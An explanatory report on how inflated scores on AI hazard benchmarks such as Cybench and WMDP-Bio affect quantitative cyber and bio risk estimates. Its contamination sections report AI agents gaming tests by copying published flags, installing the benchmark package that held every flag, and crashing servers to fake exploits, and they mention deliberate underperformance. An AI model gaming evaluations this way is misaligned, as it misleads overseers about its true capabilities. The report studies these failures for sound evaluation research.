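# Whether inflated hazard benchmark scores make AI risk estimates too cautious or too complacent

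## How does a benchmark score become a probability of harm?

AI risk modeling is the attempt to estimate in advance how much harm people could do with the help of an AI model and how likely that harm is. The field is young, and most decisions about releasing AI models still rest on a simpler method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the usual practice: a company defines a level of dangerous skill, assigns safeguards to it, and tests whether a new model has reached it. These tests measure the skill but not how much damage it would lead to, so they can't show how much a given safeguard helps. Older industries have gone further. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and an engineer can check a design against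 that number.

To produce a comparable number for AI, a risk modeler has to convert a test score into a probability of harm. The test score may be higher than the AI model's real skill warrants, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. The effect of this score inflation on the risk estimate depends on how the modeler uses the score, though inflation would seem to make the estimate too cautious, because a higher score suggests a higher risk.

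Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a source of risk, from harm, which is what the victims suffer. An AI model's ability to find flaws in a bank's software is a hazard, and the money the bank loses when criminals lock its files is harm. An ability does no damage until somebody uses it, gets past the defences and reaches something worth taking. A risk model is a calculation that follows these steps. The quantities in it, such as the number of criminal gangs and the chance that a gang gets its malware to run, are called risk factors.

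A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks meant to measure how much of a dangerous skill an AI model has. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. If a gang succeeds in 25 of 100 attempts on its own and in 35 of 100 with an AI model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

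Nobody has records that show how such a percentage changes as AI improves, so modelers ask experts, following a structured procedure meant to limit bias. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses this method, called elicitation, to estimate the risks of power plants. Modelers turn the experts' answers into a score-to-harm mapping, a table or curve that gives a probability or size of harm for each benchmark result. This is attractive because the experts have to answer only once. When a new AI model is tested on the benchmark, the modeler can look up its score in the mapping.

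### The Cybench pilot

In March 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published an early mapping of this kind, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It uses a scenario in which a crime group attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group sends tailored phishing emails, gets into the company's systems, installs malware, moves through the network, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. The pilot covered only the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. It assumed that the phishing had worked and that the group had full use of an AI model.

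Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that a group without AI had a 25% chance of success, and the experts received this figure as a starting point. They then looked at five Cybench tasks in rising order of difficulty, measured by the fastest human team's time. The easiest, analysing a malicious script, had taken 7 minutes. The hardest, getting past a firewall that blocks digits, quotation marks and many common commands, had taken five and a half hours, and only four Cybench tasks had taken longer. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a number, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it.

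For the AI models of that time, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimated chance of success rose from 25% to 30–35%. For a model that solves the whole benchmark, as AI models have since done, it rose to 40–65%. Murray and colleagues also fitted a curve through the answers, giving less weight to points on which the experts disagreed, to roughly estimate the probability for tasks of intermediate difficulty.

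These figures come from only a few experts. The researchers invited twenty and eleven accepted, but two of those could not attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven finished, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. That left five complete sets of answers, three from one discussion group and two from the other. The table gives the range of final estimates in each group. Its first two rows also include estimates from two experts who answered only those tasks.

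| Cybench task | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups agreed on the easiest task but differed by more than thirty percentage points on the hardest. The five experts' answers there averaged about 58%, a figure none of them had given.

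Group A argued that many crime groups have limited technical ability, and that an AI model able to solve a very hard puzzle would supply the skill they lack. The harder puzzles also seemed to this group to come close to the conditions of real malware development. Group B argued that a competition puzzle is an isolated technical problem, while real malware development is messy and requires handling many connected problems at once. It added that using an AI model well in the middle of an operation is a rare skill. In this group's view, even a model that solves the hardest puzzle in the set raises the gang's probability only from 25% to 38%.

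Group A and Group B disagree about the construct gap, which is the difference between the skill a test measures, even when it measures it fairly, and the skill that causes harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that writing more puzzles would not close this gap. They would prefer uplift studies, which compare people who work with an AI model to people who work without one. If Group B is right, the curve is nearly flat, so an inflated score has little effect on the estimate. If Group A is right, wrongly crediting a model with one more hard puzzle can raise the estimate by more than ten percentage points.

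It is hard to know how much of the split was considered judgement, because the groups talked separately and each settled on its own rationale. One member of Group B wrote, beside a first estimate for the last task, that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the task was to whether it resembled a real network. Five answers reached this way may amount to little more than two independent opinions.

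Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate with each task simply because the tasks came in rising order. They disagreed about whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or every time, which matters a lot for an AI model that succeeds on one try in five. Human solve time is also a rough guide to difficulty. The third task had taken people about three times as long as the second, yet nobody in Group A rated it as more useful to an attacker. One of them thought it was more tedious and less creative.

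### From one step to a yearly total

The pilot gives a single probability. To arrive at harm one also needs to know how many gangs there are, how often they try and what a successful attack costs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put these together in December 2025 for nine scenarios, which range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals the designs of missiles. Their method has six steps:

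1. Choose the scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into risk factors.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. This is the baseline, and it comes from crime statistics, incident reports and expert review.
4. Pick an indicator for each factor. In practice this means a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
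6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into a distribution of yearly damage. A computer does this by drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times.

The formula at the centre is a multiplication:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues take its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as initial access (getting in) and lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next). They treat an attack as successful only if every step succeeds:

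P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ is success at the first step, s₂ success at the second, and so on. B is the AI model's result on that step's benchmark, or the baseline if there is no AI. The vertical bar means "given". Each step refers only to the one before it, because an attacker who has completed step four must have completed the first three. If an attacker can complete a step by either of two independent methods, with chances a and b of success, the chance for that step is a + b − ab.

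In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, copy the data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI there would be 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success and causing about $0.8 million in damage per success, or roughly $102 million a year in total. The 6.4% is the product of the success rates of each step in the attack. Initial access succeeds 60% of the time, running the malicious code 50%, gaining administrator rights 70%, lateral movement 65% and the final encryption 80%. Those five rates multiply to 11%, and several easier steps lower the product further.

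The count of gangs is less certain than it looks. It starts from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators. The researchers suppose that 200 of these are teams of the right size, 80 of those teams target companies this small, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of those get in through software flaws. They consider anywhere from 1 to 40 gangs plausible.

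AI enters the calculation through B, which comes from only two benchmarks across all nine scenarios, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the ransomware scenario, experts estimated ten factors, five using BountyBench (including the number of gangs and the number of attempts) and five using Cybench. A wrong score on either benchmark therefore distorts several factors at once, and the formula multiplies those factors together. Some of the pairings are also loose. Cybench is used to estimate success at extorting the ransom because nothing better was available and its cryptography puzzles have some bearing on how well a gang encrypts the files.

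A raw percentage does not fit into the formula either. The experts answered questions about the hardest task an AI model can solve, so the modeler has to convert the percentage into a specific task. Murray and colleagues define the hardest task a model can solve as one where it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on all easier ones, and mostly fails on anything harder. Real AI models fit this pattern less neatly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. Murray and colleagues counted the five tasks missing from that run as failures and assumed that the 20 solved tasks were the 20 easiest, which placed the model at a task that had taken people 45 minutes. They then used the experts' estimates for the closest easier task the experts had been shown, which had taken people 11 minutes.

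On BountyBench, OpenAI's o3, running in the company's Codex coding tool, solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 by difficulty. The researchers added up the ranks to get 113, then credited the AI model with every task up to the 14th, because 1 to 14 is the longest run of ranks that fits within that total (it adds up to 105). They note that the result allowed three tries per task, which slightly overstates the skill, and they call the procedure imperfect. It can assign the same level to two AI models with quite different strengths, and later steps in the risk estimate then treat them as equally dangerous.

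### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. For each factor and each level of AI skill, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert gave fifty such sets of numbers. The group then discussed the results online and answered again.

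Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken more expert time than the project could get. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists, including a malware engineer and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel.

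The two panels' probability estimates were close, within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower than the human experts did for quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack. Because the formula multiplies the factors, these gaps compound, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The humans also became less certain as the imagined AI model became more capable, as one would hope in a question about the future, but the simulated panel showed no such pattern. For some factors it even gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt had said that an AI model able to do the harder task could also do the easier one. The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a value of a third of the baseline,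 apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same number for every task.

The best AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline's. An AI model that fully solved both benchmarks would raise the estimated damage again. The ranges are very wide. In the smaller-company ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's estimate for such a model runs from about $30 million a year at the 5th percentile to $2.9 billion at the 95th.

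Several simplifications in these risk models bias the estimates in a known direction, however good the benchmark scores are. They assume that defenders do not respond and that safeguards never limit attackers' access to the AI model's dangerous abilities. Both assumptions make the estimate too high. Experts gave ranges for the average loss, not the worst one, so rare catastrophic attacks probably get too little weight, which makes the estimate too low. Murray and colleagues also leave out the link between an attack's success rate and its popularity, though attacks that work more often would presumably attract more gangs.

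Partly for these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They are more confident in comparisons, such as which steps in an attack AI helps with most. Comparisons are safer when an error affects all the factors alike, but less so when it affects only one benchmark. If BountyBench scores were inflated and Cybench scores were not, AI would appear to help more with initial access than with lateral movement, and a defender who followed that ranking would spend money in the wrong place.

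The experts gave their answers about a hypothetical AI model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The modeler then applies those answers to a real model based on its benchmark score, which is sound only if models with equal scores have equal skill. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks with fixed scoring so that a given result would always represent the same capability, but fixed scoring only ensures that two models get the same marks for the same answers. One model may have worked out an answer that the other had seen before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on accurate evaluations, but the error they discuss is a score that is too low, either because the testers made too little effort to bring out the skill or because the model deliberately underperformed. They do not work through the effect of a score that is too high.

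Murray and colleagues also encouraged the experts to consider what else an AI model could do if it could solve a given puzzle, since a gang needs much more than puzzle-solving. In the discussion of the ransomware scenario, the human panel heard a reason to doubt that such inferences will remain valid. Earlier AI models got most of their ability from general training on text, so one that was good at code was usually good at negotiation as well. Newer models get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. They can become very strong at technical work without getting better at writing or persuading. The mapping the experts drew in 2025 therefore relies on a given score indicating the same skill in every AI model, including models built after they answered.

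## How do hazard scores become inflated, and by how much?

A benchmark score is inflated when it exceeds the model's real skill at what the test should measure. An inflated score causes errors when it is mapped to harm. People also call a score inflated when the problem is actually a construct gap or saturation, which have different causes and need different fixes.

Cybench, a benchmark made up of hacking puzzles, provides a clear example of inflation. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs for cheating and found four attempts that received full marks for hacking even though OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 had looked up a published solution on the web.

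WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has a construct gap by design. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that a public test can't contain dangerous instructions, so the questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information. A model could legitimately earn a perfect score and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chemistry questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or whether it can apply its knowledge in a multi-step task. Hacking tests have a similar weakness, because success at single steps does not reliably predict success at a whole attack, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). In biology, laboratory trials can measure this gap directly.

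A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested leading models on hacking puzzles, and the best of them solved nearly all the puzzles of medium to hard difficulty, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). Only the institute's hardest puzzles could still distinguish these models from a better one.

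A tester can reduce inflation by cleaning up the questions, and saturation by adding harder ones. Neither repair does anything about a construct gap.

### Answers in the training data, or within reach

Test answers usually get into training data unintentionally. Contest organisers publish a puzzle, players post their solutions, a benchmark reuses the puzzle, and a developer later gathers training text from the same websites. Cybersecurity is especially exposed because its benchmarks often draw on the public material that developers use to train security models, as *MiST* (2026) points out. NYU CTF Bench, for example, came out in 2024 with puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so its training data could have included both the puzzles and their solutions. Lee, Bae and Yun could not confirm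 this because they had no access to that data.

An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use tools, can also find the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that writing a test after the model's training ended doesn't prevent this if the agent can go online, and that keeping the questions secret works only until they can be reached online.

Lee and colleagues gave a hacking agent a web search tool, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, 63 in which the agent copied the flag from an outside source and 8 in which it followed a published solution. Once, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag. Some of the rise may not be inflation, because human players also search the web for general techniques. An attacker would have web access too, so testing the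 agent without it could understate the danger, but an attacker would not find a published solution for breaking into a particular company's network.

A puzzle's own files often expose the flag, so the agent doesn't need the web to find it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. The models recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them after attacking the target. Human reviewers confirmed that the models had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning alone. There was no confirmed attack or reasoning behind the remaining 16.2%. Direct exposure explained 151 of these flags, and memory or outside lookup explained only 17. For these models, careless puzzle construction inflated scores much more than contaminated training data did.

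The unsupported share was highest on Cybench, the benchmark that the risk models of Murray and colleagues rely on, at 31.0%. Hamin and Edelman report a far lower figure from CAISI's log search, which found that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI's is a share of all attempts, including failed ones, and covers only cheating that a person had confirmed, mostly by older models. The figure from Milner and colleagues is the share of recovered flags that lacked evidence of an attack or a valid derivation. They relied on AI judges for most of the sorting, and security researchers who re-judged a sample agreed with about 87% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place.

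Faulty scoring can also inflate hazard scores. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a known software flaw, for instance to make a server stop responding. Some agents instead flooded the server with data until it went down. Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 4.8% of the logs contain such false successes. CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, gives credit for an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 of them (22.4%). In 110, the description and the repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. Passing such a task may still take real skill, so the 22.4% figure doesn't measure how much scores are inflated.

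### Clues in the wording of WMDP-Bio

The options in a multiple-choice test can also give away the answer. The best evidence of this in a hazard benchmark concerns WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw the options without the questions scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3, probably didn't get its score by remembering the test, because its reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP came out.

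All three models got the same 405 questions right in this way, or 31.8% of the test. Random guessing would have produced about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a cleaner test. They tried both sets on three small language models they had trained themselves. They trained one on ordinary data and the other two on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats, using a weaker filter for one and a stronger filter for the other.

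| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model scored almost ten points lower on the cleaner set. Some of that difference may not be inflation, because the table suggests that real knowledge also helps on the shortcut questions. Strong filtering lowered scores by 24 points on those questions and by only 8.5 points on the others. If only clues in the wording mattered, taking biology out of the training data should have made little difference. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. A model that sees only the options could pick the right one because that option is the longest, or because the model recognises a correct description of how the virus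 copies itself. Removing such questions therefore takes out some easy ones along with the badly written ones.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a stricter version from the 1,076 questions that make sense without answer options. Instead of showing the model all four answers together, the tester measures how probable the model finds each one separately and counts the most probable as the model's choice. The filtered models' scores dropped to about chance on this version. Their 34–35% on the cleaner multiple-choice set may therefore still come partly from comparing the options.

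How much clues add also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k) × g

A model that knows 30% of the answers scores 47.5% if it guesses blindly on the rest (g = 25%) and 65% if clues let it guess right half the time. For a model that knows 80%, the two scores are 85% and 90%. The clues add 17.5 points to the weaker model's score and 5 to the stronger model's, so they also make models look more alike than they are.

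Scores on the full WMDP-Bio are close together. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports 85.2% for a cheap commercial model that picks among given options and cannot write text. This score makes the model look about as dangerous as the other two, even though it could not write a plan for an attacker.

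### Practice on the format, and one lucky try

A model can also score higher by getting used to a test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two of their models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, a general-purpose exam, after filtering out biology research. Scores on the cleaner WMDP-Bio set rose by only two points. Both models had already seen a lot of multiple-choice material, so the result measures the effect of extra practice and provides little evidence about the effect of first exposure to the format.

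The effect may be larger in hacking. Milner and colleagues cite CTF-Dojo, a project that raised agents' scores by up to 11.6 points by training them on 486 successful puzzle attempts. Some of that gain is presumably real skill, since people also learn to hack from such puzzles. But the developers chose attempts that had produced the right flag without checking how, so the training may have taught agents any shortcuts those attempts used. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gain is real skill and how much comes from shortcuts.

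The scoring rule can add still more. Lee and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, a common rule known as pass@3. If a model has a chance p of solving a puzzle on each independent try, its chance of getting credit in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A pass@3 score gives a model credit for a task if any of three tries succeeds. A model that succeeds on one try in five gets credit 49% of the time with three tries and 89% with ten. A model that succeeds on only 54% of tries gets credit 90% of the time with three. Murray and colleagues' mapping requires success more than nine times in ten, so a pass@3 score is the wrong input for it. Whether pass@3 exaggerates the danger depends on the attack. A gang can test malware on its own computers as often as it likes, but a failed attempt inside a company's network may alert the defenders.

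A model's total score on a multiple-choice test can be steady even when its individual answers are unreliable. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave a model each WMDP question on biology and cybersecurity four times, with the options in a different order each time. Its total cybersecurity score moved by less than a point, but its answers changed with the order on 37.4% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with 10.6% of the biology questions. The model answered 63% of the cybersecurity questions correctly in the original order, but the reported error rates imply that it answered only about 49% correctly in all four orders. These results come from one unusual model, and language models that write out their reasoning may be steadier.

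### Measuring the inflation

Researchers can detect memorised answers by changing how a question looks without changing what it takes to solve it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions on MMLU, a general-purpose benchmark included here only for comparison, lowered six models' scores by 7.0 points on average. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of 16 hacking puzzles from the Cybench and InterCode benchmarks so that the same attack still worked. Across 13 model set-ups, however, the success rate fell only slightly, from 98.0% on the originals to 97.3% after the researchers renamed everything in the code, so the models were evidently not relying on familiar names.

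When Honarvar and colleagues inserted several kinds of useless code at once, success fell to 64.0%. The drop probably doesn't reflect a large inflation, because the extra code made the puzzles longer to work through. Across the whole experiment, nearly 98% of failures came from running out of the text budget, and about 1% from wrong flags. The researchers also chose puzzles that models could already solve, so their results cannot be applied to harder ones.

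Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares report a score of 80.1% on a paraphrased version of WMDP-Bio, five points lower than on the original. The paraphrased version has only 811 questions, so part of the difference may come from which questions were left out.

Another approach is to test models on questions written after they were trained. Lee and colleagues entered three models, each running in two agent programs, in five live hacking contests in 2025. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the older puzzles in NYU CTF Bench. Ratings from a contest website suggest the two sets are about equally hard, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

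In one experiment, the agent was told not to use any prior knowledge of the puzzle, in order to isolate the effect of contamination. Its successes on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%. This is weak evidence because the difference is only 14 puzzles, a model cannot forget on request, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a 29% fall after 71 memorised solutions were removed, but it seems to confuse this experiment with a separate one on web search.

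Other comparisons found no sign of contamination. In *PentestEval* (2025), a test of the separate stages of a break-in, models had no consistent advantage on flaws made public before their training ended. In *AICrypto* (2025), models tended to do worse on 85 cryptography puzzles that had official solutions online than on 65 that had none. These findings count against a large effect but do not rule one out. *Test of Time* (2025) describes questions that a language model wrote from papers, some of them known to be in the training data. Scores were no lower on questions from papers published after the training cutoff, so contamination can be present even when scores do not drop.

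The cleanest way to measure inflation would be to write one pool of questions, publish half, keep the other half secret and later compare models' scores on the two halves. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a biology or hacking benchmark. Biology seems to lack even a rough estimate of contamination. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares say only that they cannot rule it out for the questions they used. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote a mostly new set of biology research tasks, *LABBench2*, on which models scored 26 to 46 points lower than on the old set. But they made the tasks harder on purpose, for example by replacing multiple choice with open answers, so the drop can't be used to measure inflation.

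The hacking results give some support for applying a single discount to all models' scores within one benchmark. In the study by Lee and colleagues, all three models scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on the old puzzles as in live contests, and their ranking stayed the same. Between benchmarks, the discount varies widely. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an actual attack, scores fell by about 11 points on CTFTiny and about 30 on InterCode. This rule is too strict, since it also rejects flags that a model correctly worked out by reasoning. Even so, the size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, so a statistical model that infers skill from scores would need a separate estimate of inflation for each benchmark.

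## Does an inflated score always make the risk estimate too high?

Someone who learns that a hazard benchmark score is inflated may conclude that the risk estimate built on it is too high, and that it is safe to leave the error alone. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The mapping rises with the score, so a higher score never gives a lower estimate of harm.
2. The experts drew the mapping for honest scores. Their answer for a given score is their answer for a model that really has the skill.
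3. Decision-makers read the estimate as an absolute level of risk and do not subtract another model's estimate from it.
4. Nobody has already allowed for the inflation, neither the experts in their answers nor the modeler afterwards.

If all four hold, an inflated score makes the risk estimate too high or, where the curve is flat, leaves it unchanged. Let t be the score that a model's latent skill (its real ability, which nobody can observe directly) would earn on a clean test, b the inflation, and f the mapping from score to estimate. The tester sees t + b. Because f never falls as the score rises, f(t + b) is at least as large as f(t), the figure the experts intended for this model. Based on Group A's answers in the Cybench pilot, for example, one wrongly credited hard puzzle can add more than ten percentage points to the estimate.

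No AI risk modeler appears to have argued in print that an inflated score always makes the risk estimate too high, but people imply it when they know a score is inflated and leave the estimate unchanged. Researchers in other fields make a similar claim openly. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes the claim that contaminated data only weaken an effect, so that the estimate is conservative, as "a very common defence in applied work". The paper studies price data in which an automatic detector had marked many events that never happened, and it measures the same price movements in two ways. At five seconds, the false events raised one measure from 0.068 to 0.082 and lowered the other from 0.79 to 0.48. The direction of the error depended on the calculation as well as the data, and the same is true of hazard scores.

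### What a low score can show

The argument works best when a model scores low. If inflation can only raise a score, the model's real skill is no higher than its score suggests, so we can be more confident that a low-scoring model lacks the skill. One of the small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on strongly filtered data scored 39.9% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It knew about 20% of the answers if it guessed the rest at random, and fewer if clues in the options helped it guess.

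*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in tests. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for AI developers, has the developer set a limit for each of several benchmarks, well below the scores of human experts and leading models. A new model counts as below the hazard level only if it scores under every limit. Under this rule, inflation can push a harmless model over a limit and lead to extra scrutiny, but it can't cause a dangerous model to be counted as below the hazard level.

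*Safety Cases* (2024) calls a low score conservative evidence only when the model falls far short of the dangerous level, because better tools built around the model after release may bring out more ability. Scores can also be too low because of weak prompting or because the model deliberately underperforms. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. But an inflated score is not a lower bound, and when a score has both errors it is neither a lower nor an upper bound, so evaluators must estimate the net direction of the error.

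### Mappings that dip, or already contain a discount

A higher benchmark score can map to a lower risk estimate. In Murray and colleagues' pilot, three members of Group A gave estimates for both the second puzzle and the harder third one, and their average was about 42% for the second and 39% for the third. On those figures, a model wrongly credited with solving the third puzzle gets a slightly lower risk estimate than it should.

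In two of the nine scenarios in Murray and colleagues' later study, the simulated experts also estimated less damage from the best AI models of late 2025 than from the baseline, an AI that cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task. If a model's real skill were that low, a score inflated to the level of those best models would reduce the estimated damage in those scenarios.

These dips are probably mistakes, and a modeler can smooth them out. But the steady rise in the human panel's answers may also be partly artificial. Murray and colleagues suggest the experts may have given rising estimates because they saw all the tasks at once.

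The premise about honest scores is harder to check. The pilot asked about an imaginary model that really could solve each puzzle, but at least one expert, a member of Group A, also considered existing models. This expert wrote that they could probably already solve the easiest puzzle, and that if this helped attackers much, some effect should have been visible. That is sensible evidence, but it depends on the scores of real models. If those scores were inflated, the lack of a visible effect is partly due to the models' lower real skill, and the mapping already reflects some of the inflation.

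Suppose models that score 60 on an inflated benchmark have a real skill of 40. Experts have seen these models do little damage, so they assign a low probability of harm to a score of 60. A later model scores 60 on a corrected version of the benchmark, and its real skill is 60. If the experts still use their old mapping from scores to probabilities, their estimate for this model will be too low. Correcting the benchmark without updating the mapping can therefore make the risk estimate less accurate.

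Experts may also discount a score on purpose. Group B put the gang's chance of success with a model that can solve the hardest puzzle at 38%, only 13 points above the baseline, because it judged real malware work to be messier than puzzles. A modeler who knows that Cybench scores are inflated might lower the model's level before using the mapping, say from the fifth puzzle to the second, for which Group B gave 27–28%. That would cut the uplift from 13 points to about 3.

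Whether 3 points is right depends on what Group B was discounting. Its stated reason was the construct gap, which is a separate error from inflation. If the experts allowed only for the gap and the modeler allows only for inflation, both discounts are justified. If the discounts overlap, the same doubt lowers the estimate twice. An expert who distrusts puzzle scores may not separate doubts about whether puzzles resemble real attacks from doubts about whether models really solve them. The modeler's correction may also mix the two errors. If it comes from comparing puzzle scores with success in realistic attacks, it includes the construct gap, which Group B had already taken into account.

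The pilot's records do not show how much overlap there was, because Group B wrote down few reasons for its numbers. Group A also discounted, though less. One of its members assumed the second puzzle was easier than real work because it used a toy program, and expected an AI model to be less effective on complex programs. A modeler who corrected only Group B's answers for double counting would miss Group A's discount.

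Companies also discount high scores without explaining how. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did so well on a fourth that OpenAI called that test close to saturation. OpenAI still judged the model to be below its high-risk threshold, without explaining why. It may have been allowing for inflation, for the construct gap or for neither. An outside modeler who starts from OpenAI's judgement and then lowers the risk estimate to correct for inflation could be repeating a correction that OpenAI had already made.

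### When the estimate is a difference

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. It can only be calculated from a baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models available. Developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

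The choice of baseline determines which way an inflated score shifts the risk estimate. Murray and colleagues use a baseline in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. No model's score enters that baseline, so an inflated score for the new model still makes its marginal risk look too high. With a post-AI baseline, the modeler subtracts the baseline model's score from the new model's.

Suppose an older model has a true skill of 40 but scores 85, and a new model has a true skill of 60 and scores 88. The apparent gain is 3 points, while the real gain is 20. Both scores are too high, yet the difference between them is far too low. In general,

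apparent gain = real gain + (inflation of the new score − inflation of the old score)

which here is 20 + (28 − 45) = 3.

Easy guessing produces this pattern by itself. By the formula for guessing, k + (1 − k) × g, two models with the same guessing rate g differ less in score than in the share k of answers they know:

apparent gain = (1 − g) × real gain

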